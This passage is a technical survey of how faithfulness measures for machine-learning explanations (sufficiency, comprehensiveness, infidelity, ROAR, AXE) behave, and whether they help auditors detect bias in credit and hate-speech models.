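Two common measures apply to explanations that name a set of features, $R$. Let $s(x)$ be the score that the model gives to its chosen output for input $x$, such as the probability of default. Let $x^R$ be the input with only the named features left in, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with the named features taken out. Shanklin and colleagues give these definitions, which come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for language models:

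$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Good results are a low sufficiency value, which means that the named features alone produce almost the same score, and a high comprehensiveness value, which means that the score falls when those features are removed.

Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 ("refuse") if an applicant has a collection account ($a$) or a recent bankruptcy ($b$), and one applicant has both. The explanation "$a$" omits the bankruptcy, but its sufficiency value is still 0, which is perfect, because the model would refuse someone with only a collection account. The omission shows up in the comprehensiveness value, which is also 0 but is the worst possible score here, because without $a$ the model would still refuse on account of $b$.

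The reverse happens if the model refuses only people who have both.

| Model refuses if | Explanation | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ or $b$ | $a$ | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ or $b$ | $a$ and $b$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and $b$ | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, removing $a$ is enough to reverse the decision, so comprehensiveness is perfect even though the explanation leaves out $b$. Only sufficiency reveals the omission. An auditor looking for unreported factors therefore needs both measures, as well as a limit on the explanation's length, because an explanation that includes every feature gets a perfect score on both. The ERASER benchmark averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in a text.

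Infidelity is a measure for feature attributions, which give each feature a score instead of just naming some. It comes from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). If $\phi$ is the list of scores and $I$ is a change subtracted from the input, then

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term, $\phi^{\top} I$, is the change in output predicted from the scores, and the part in square brackets is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better.

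The result depends on which features the test removes. If a model refuses when $a$ or $b$ is present, removing only one of them when both are present changes nothing. If the test removes only one feature at a time, the best attribution therefore gives both a score of zero, as if neither mattered. If the test is equally likely to remove $a$, $b$ or both, the zero scores have an infidelity of 1/3. The best attribution then gives each feature a score of 1/3, with an infidelity of 1/9. The Shapley values, 1/2 each, have an infidelity of 1/6.

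"On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations" shows that many existing explanation methods minimise infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. This helps us understand the methods, but it makes infidelity a poor way to compare them impartially, because the choice of changes can favour one of them. The paper also reports that infidelity agreed with people's judgements in a setting where the right explanation was known.

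### Deleting features, and retraining afterwards

Removing a feature from an input usually means replacing it with something else, such as an average value or a grey patch. The result may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model's output changes, the cause could be the missing information or just the unfamiliar input.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took a ResNet-50 that classified ImageNet photographs with 76.68% accuracy and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the first network could not use it because it had not been trained on damaged photographs.

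The effect also varies between types of model. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50 changed its predictions sooner than a vision transformer as more patches of an image were blacked out. A deletion test could therefore make an explanation of the ResNet look better for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each explanation method, the researcher removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what remains, and records how far accuracy falls. A larger drop means the method ranked the pixels better. As a control, the researcher does the same with a random ranking.

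Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining with an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features were informative. They removed features according to the worst possible ranking, which put the four informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the informative ones.

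They then applied ROAR to 18 methods on three large photograph datasets, training five networks for each version of the data. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a gradient map, did much better.

Retraining creates a different problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. The network being tested is no longer the one the explanation describes. Suppose a network relies on a hospital's tag, and its heat maps correctly mark the tag. The researcher removes the tag and trains a new network, which may learn to use the bones instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give a bad score to an explanation that correctly identified the bias. This applies to any redundant feature, since accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed.

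The retrained network can also learn from the shape of the holes left by removed pixels. If the removed pixels always trace the outline of a bird, that outline can identify the species. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem, known as class information leakage, and a 2022 variant called ROAD, which fills the holes with noisy estimates to make their shape harder to detect.

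Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further weakness in ROAR that ROAD does not fix. They blurred heat maps before using them to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

The likely reason is the shape of the removed regions. A network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing beak. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random, without using any explanation. A retrained network was 71% accurate when they removed scattered pixels and 28% accurate when they removed a single rectangle. An explanation method can therefore score well on ROAR by highlighting smooth blobs.

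Song and colleagues also proved that a less informative explanation can get a better ROAR result. In their example, the label equals the first of two features, and the explanation marks whichever feature the model relies on. Replacing it with a fixed map that always marks the first feature improves the ROAR result, although the map no longer depends on the model. Explanations score better on ROAR when they mark features that predict the label, but an auditor who suspects a shortcut needs to know which features the model uses.

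### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating data for which they know the right explanation. But they first have to decide what makes an explanation right, and the planted-bias experiments described earlier used only one possible definition.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* proposes another, the statistical association property. An explanation method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome:

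$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

where $e_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $y$ is the outcome, and the symbol on the right means "is not independent of".

This requirement can conflict with faithfulness. In the earlier bank example, the income column combines regular pay with bonuses, but only regular pay predicts repayment, so a good model subtracts the bonus from the income. For an applicant with £30,000 in pay and a £10,000 bonus, its output in thousands of pounds is $40 - 10 = 30$. If a tester replaces the bonus with an average value of £4,000, the output rises to 36. Including the bonus would therefore improve an explanation's score on a deletion test but count as an error on a test for statistical association, so no explanation can satisfy both.

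The property suits someone who wants to learn about repayment, while the deletion test suits someone studying the model. "Explainable AI needs formalization" argues that most users want to learn about the outcome rather than the model without realising it, because they use explanations to check data, make discoveries or decide what to change in the world. It lists pixel flipping, a standard deletion test of faithfulness, among the procedures that give importance to features unrelated to the outcome.

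The argument matters for detecting discrimination. For example, a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would use age to adjust the blood-pressure reading. Age would get a large attribution, and an auditor could mistake a sensible correction for age discrimination. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to know how age, blood pressure and the disease are related in the data, and cannot learn this from the model's outputs alone.

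*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested explanation methods on synthetic data and found that various methods failed to dismiss suppressor variables. The paper says it is hard to estimate how large the problem is in practice. It recommends running simulations with realistic data from the relevant field before relying on a method, which would at least show how many false alarms to expect.

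### AXE and models with matching predictions

Deletion tests have a more serious weakness when someone is trying to hide a model's bias. An earlier attack by Slack and colleagues exploits the fact that LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial inputs. The attacker builds a model that discriminates on real records but uses a harmless decoy feature whenever an input looks artificial. LIME or SHAP then reports the decoy. A deletion test also runs the model on artificial inputs, so it may confirm the false explanation.

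Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose a test that uses only real records. Their method, AXE, works as follows:

1. Take one applicant's explanation and pick the $n$ features with the largest scores.
2. Find the $k$ other applicants who are most similar on those features, ignoring all the others.
3. Predict the model's decision for the applicant from its decisions for those neighbours.
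4. Repeat this for every applicant. The share of correct predictions is the score.

AXE is based on the idea that important features should be enough to predict what the model does. Rawal and colleagues tried it on ten models that Slack's attack had modified, using data on German credit, COMPAS and crime in US communities. Every model decided by race or gender. The researchers wrote competing explanations by hand, each naming a single feature, and checked whether AXE and two other measures, PGI and PGU, scored the true one above the decoys. PGI measures how much the output changes when the named features are altered, and a larger change is better. PGU measures the change when the other features are altered, and a smaller change is better. The last two columns show one of the ten tests, the German credit model built to fool LIME, with PGU's sign reversed so that higher is always better.

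| Measure | Preferred the true explanation | Score for the true feature | Score for the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGI | 7 of 10 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| PGU | 3 of 10 | −0.486 | −0.536 |
| AXE | 10 of 10 | 1.000 | 0.680 |

AXE clearly succeeded against this particular attack. It is less clear how AXE would do with ordinary explanations, because in this test one feature decided everything and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. A bias that changes 4% of decisions would be much harder to find, because if income explained the other 96%, an explanation that named only income would score about 0.96.

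AXE can also miss an omitted reason, in the same way that sufficiency can. In the model that refuses people with $a$ or $b$, every neighbour who has a collection account gets a refusal, so the explanation "$a$" scores a perfect 1 without mentioning $b$. AXE also has difficulty with proxies. If postcode indicated race almost perfectly, an explanation that named postcode would score nearly as well as one that named race, whichever the model used. This happens because AXE avoids artificial inputs, and only an artificial record can separate two features that always go together in real ones.

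Rawal and colleagues also criticise tests that compare explanations of linear models with the models' weights. Several of these tests check only the order and sign of the scores. A model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 therefore has the same correct answer as one with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and an explanation gets no credit for showing how the models differ.

### Why the measures disagree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Tomsett and colleagues showing that several popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly with one another. The method that ranks first on one measure often ranks last on another. The paper recommends reporting several measures and noting where they disagree.

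Even a single measure is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored explanations of many similarly accurate models, using a rank correlation that is about 0 for random explanations. SHAP averaged 0.63 on house prices but only about 0.3 on wine quality, where the 11 chemical features are correlated. Both averages are well above chance, but nobody could call 0.3 faithful or unfaithful without knowing what score is achievable on the wine data.

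Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which three measures disagree completely about the same output. The model has four features and outputs a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. The table compares three attributions. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each attribution's two highest-scoring features.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
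|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution is the best on one measure. The first exactly matches the effect of removing each feature, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 produce a score of only 1 without the other two, so they are nearly useless on their own. Feature 1 matters a great deal in combination with the others, which a list of four numbers cannot fully describe.

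To explain such conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues break each of eight existing measures into three parts: which altered inputs it compares with the original, what it counts as a good result for the explanation, and how it combines the results. Infidelity compares the original with a range of altered inputs, checks how accurately the explanation predicts the change in the model's output, and averages the results. Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison and counts a large fall in the output as good.

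They conclude that the measures disagree because they test different claims, not because some are inaccurate. An explanation that names two features might mean that the output depends on them, that they are enough to produce it, or that they matter more than the rest. Each of these can be true or false independently of the others. One therefore has to decide what the explanation is supposed to mean before choosing a measure, and that decision depends on what people will use the explanation for.

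The argument is convincing for the example above. But Shanklin and colleagues also take the eight measures as evidence that researchers share one basic idea of faithfulness. Their method partly guarantees this result, because they include only measures that use the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal computation would reject all eight. ROAR also falls outside the analysis, because it changes the model.

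### Evaluating a credit notice

Shanklin and colleagues apply their analysis to a procedure for choosing the reasons listed in US refusal notices. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed the procedure, and the company later filed a patent application. The procedure groups related features into factors and picks an approved profile as a reference. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's risk and the reference's risk among the factors, and lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a particular measure of faithfulness, so the procedure can be judged by whether that measure suits the purpose of a notice.

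The reference is the first choice to justify. In an invented example, each year of credit history lowers the log-odds of default by 0.2, and each late payment raises them by 0.7. An applicant has two years of history and three late payments.

| Reference profile | Share for short history | Share for late payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong: 15 years, no late payments | 2.6 | 2.1 | Short history |
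| Barely approved: 4 years, 1 late payment | 0.4 | 1.4 | Late payments |

Both calculations describe the model correctly. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the pass mark, because a notice should explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them, and show where they fell short. One of the two methods in the official guidance makes the same comparison. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers used a much stronger one in their illustration, the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

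The second choice is how to treat factors that act together. Shapley values avoid counting a joint effect twice, but they can drop a factor from the list even when correcting it would help the applicant most, as in the earlier example of credit use and short history. The regulations don't settle this, since a notice need not state how much each factor contributed. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open and ask anyone who ranks reasons by Shapley values to justify doing so.

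Regulators should fix these choices before seeing the results. Otherwise, a lender could look at the results, pick a reference that moves an embarrassing factor down the list, and still truthfully report a perfect faithfulness score.

### Do more faithful methods find more bias?

Wang and colleagues tested this in their study of hate-speech detection. They measured each attribution method's comprehensiveness and sufficiency, then compared these with how well the method's scores for words about race tracked the effect of changing those words. They found no clear link. The table shows some of their results for BERT.

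| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Correlation with measured unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.08 | −2.77 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 2.30 | 0.21 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network's layers, was the most faithful method by both measures but only average at detecting bias. The two versions of occlusion show this difference between faithfulness and bias detection more clearly, because their scores are identical except for the signs. Ignoring the signs moves words that count against the prediction to the top of the list. Removing those words makes the model more confident, which sharply lowers comprehensiveness. But for detecting bias, it doesn't matter whether a word about race pushed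 the prediction up or down.

Rank correlations calculated from the full results for all 15 methods support the conclusion for BERT. Bias detection has a correlation of −0.04 with comprehensiveness and 0.21 with sufficiency (counting low values as better). For Qwen3-4B, they are 0.56 and 0.20. Comprehensiveness and bias detection may therefore be moderately linked in the newer model, but many of the 15 methods are variants of each other, which weakens the evidence.

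Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the link is weak. First, faithfulness measures cover every word in a comment, while the search for bias concerns only a few. Second, the faithfulness tests mask words, while the fairness test replaces one group with another. The researchers advise against choosing a method for fairness work by its faithfulness scores alone.

Ease of reading was no better as a guide to whether an explanation revealed bias. In their small study, human readers rated one gradient-based method the most interpretable, at 3.2 out of 5, but the readers' judgements of bias after seeing it had a correlation of only 0.12 with measured unfairness. They rated attention the least interpretable, at 2.3, but their judgements after seeing it had a correlation of 0.40.

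Faithfulness scores can also change when fairness does not. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a language model on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty did not reduce differences between demographic groups, but it made the sufficiency of SHAP explanations worse in all five training runs. A version with randomly shuffled word pairs had the same effect, so the change had nothing to do with stereotypes. Anyone who used the explanation scores to monitor fairness would have drawn the wrong conclusion. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be measured directly.

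### What each test could catch

A missing variable can't affect any of these faithfulness scores once the model is fixed. In the first section's loan example, the model predicts a 36% risk from income and a collection account, compared with an average of 10%. An explanation that names both features has a sufficiency value of $36 - 36 = 0$ and a comprehensiveness of $36 - 10 = 26$ points, the best possible results. The model doesn't use savings, so both scores are the same for the applicant with £60,000 in savings and the applicant with none.

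More generally, each of the eight measures that Shanklin and colleagues describe can be written as

$$F(e;\, x,\, s)$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $x$ is the recorded input, and $s$ is the model's score, which the tester can compute for $x$ and for altered versions of $x$. The formula contains neither the missing variable nor the true outcome.

Two banks could both use the model $1.5x$, where $x$ is income, to predict capacity to repay. At the first bank, capacity to repay is income plus savings, and savings average half of income. At the second, it is $1.5x$ plus random noise, and savings are irrelevant. Every explanation gets the same faithfulness score at both banks, so a test that uses only these scores to decide whether savings are missing from the model can do no better than guessing.

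The scores can't reveal label bias for the same reason, as with the two hospitals with identical records. ROAR doesn't help either, because although it retrains the model, it only removes recorded features and tests the retrained model against the recorded labels.

The table lists what a faithfulness test can contribute for each fault and which other test could settle the matter.

| Fault | What a faithfulness test can show | Test that could expose the fault | Extra information it needs |
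|---|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | Nothing | Add the variable, retrain and compare errors | The variable's values |
| Unused variable | Whether the explanation is right that the model ignores it | Retrain a flexible model with and without it | None beyond the bank's records |
| Unreported factor | That the explanation is incomplete, if the effect is large | Change only that factor and rerun the model | A suspicion about what to change |
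| Spurious feature | Whether the model really uses it | Test the model where the feature no longer predicts the label | Data from elsewhere |
| Proxy | Whether the model really uses it | Compare decisions for groups who repay equally well | Group membership and repayment |
| Label bias | Nothing | Compare the labels with an independent measure | That measure, for a sample of people |
| Wrong entry | Whether the entry affected the output | Check the entry, correct it and rerun the model | The true value |

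Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model, so they are most useful for finding factors that the model uses but the explanation omits. But an average score can hide an omitted factor that rarely matters, for example if religion affects only 4% of decisions.

### A protocol for testing whether explanations reveal faults

A good faithfulness score does not show that people reading the explanation would find a fault in the model. Testing that requires human readers, and published studies already contain most of the parts of a suitable experiment. Adebayo and colleagues' study of 200 people came closest, but it asked participants to rate each model rather than say what was wrong with it, and it gave them no information from outside the model. A fuller experiment for the bank could combine six parts.

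**Paired models.** The researchers would train models in pairs that are identical except for a fault planted in one of them. El Kacemi and colleagues did this with the same data, settings and five random seeds for every version of their model. Each pair should be about equally accurate, and readers should see only applications on which both models agree. Otherwise readers could spot the faulty model by its mistakes, as participants did in the earlier study of mislabelled birds and dogs. With these controls, any difference in what readers report about the two models must come from the explanations. A third model with a harmless change, like the shuffled word pairs, would show whether readers respond to the fault or to any change in training.

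**Unnamed signals.** The test would assign each reader a fault from a varied pool, such as the version number of a form, a branch's habit of rounding figures, or a postcode that indicates race. Without being told what might be wrong, readers would describe any problem they noticed in their own words. This would show whether an explanation can make someone suspect a fault, which is harder than confirming one. Varying the visibility of the faults would also show how visible a fault must be for an explanation to do this.

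Readers would not know whether their model had a fault, and the people marking their answers would not know which model or explanation each reader had seen. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the readers knew they were looking for racial bias, so the result can't show whether they would have thought of it themselves. Blinding the markers matters because written answers are often vague, and a marker who knew about the rounding might give credit for "something odd about the numbers".

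**False-alarm rates.** Researchers would count how often readers reported faults in models that had none. Suppose explanations lead readers to report 70% of faulty models and 30% of clean ones. Out of 100 models, 10 of them faulty, readers would report 7 faulty models and 27 clean ones, so only about a fifth of their reports would be right. A bank could still find the explanations useful if it could check each report by running the model once more, but they would be much less useful if every check required new data.

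The researchers would randomly assign some readers to a control group that sees the same applications and decisions without explanations. The difference between the groups would measure how much the explanations improved on readers' own guesses, which were often good in the wolf and husky study. If 30% of people found the fault unaided and 50% found it with explanations, the experiment would need about 93 readers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Another group could see shuffled explanations, as the doctors in the insulin study did, to check whether readers benefit merely from being prompted to think about features.

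The researchers should also compute several faithfulness measures for every explanation they show, with random explanations as a baseline. They could then check whether readers find more faults when the explanations score better. Wang and colleagues tested this link mainly with automatic detection, and their six readers were too few to establish whether it holds for people.

**Outside data.** The five parts so far test faults that leave a trace in the model's behaviour. To study a missing variable, the researchers could take a dataset that includes savings and train a model without them. For a matching case in which nothing is missing, they would keep the same model and applicants but draw new repayment outcomes at random from the model's predicted probabilities, so that savings would add nothing to the prediction. The model and its explanations would be identical in both cases, so readers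 who had only those could not tell the cases apart.

Half of the readers would also receive the savings and repayment outcomes of a random sample of applicants, and half of each group would see explanations. If the sample helped readers equally with and without explanations, the improvement would be due to the data. If it helped more with explanations, that would be the first good evidence that explanations help people find out what a model lacks, perhaps by showing them which recorded features to compare with savings. In the test for label bias, the sample would instead contain an independent record of who had stopped paying, which would disagree with the bank's labels in one case and match them in the other.
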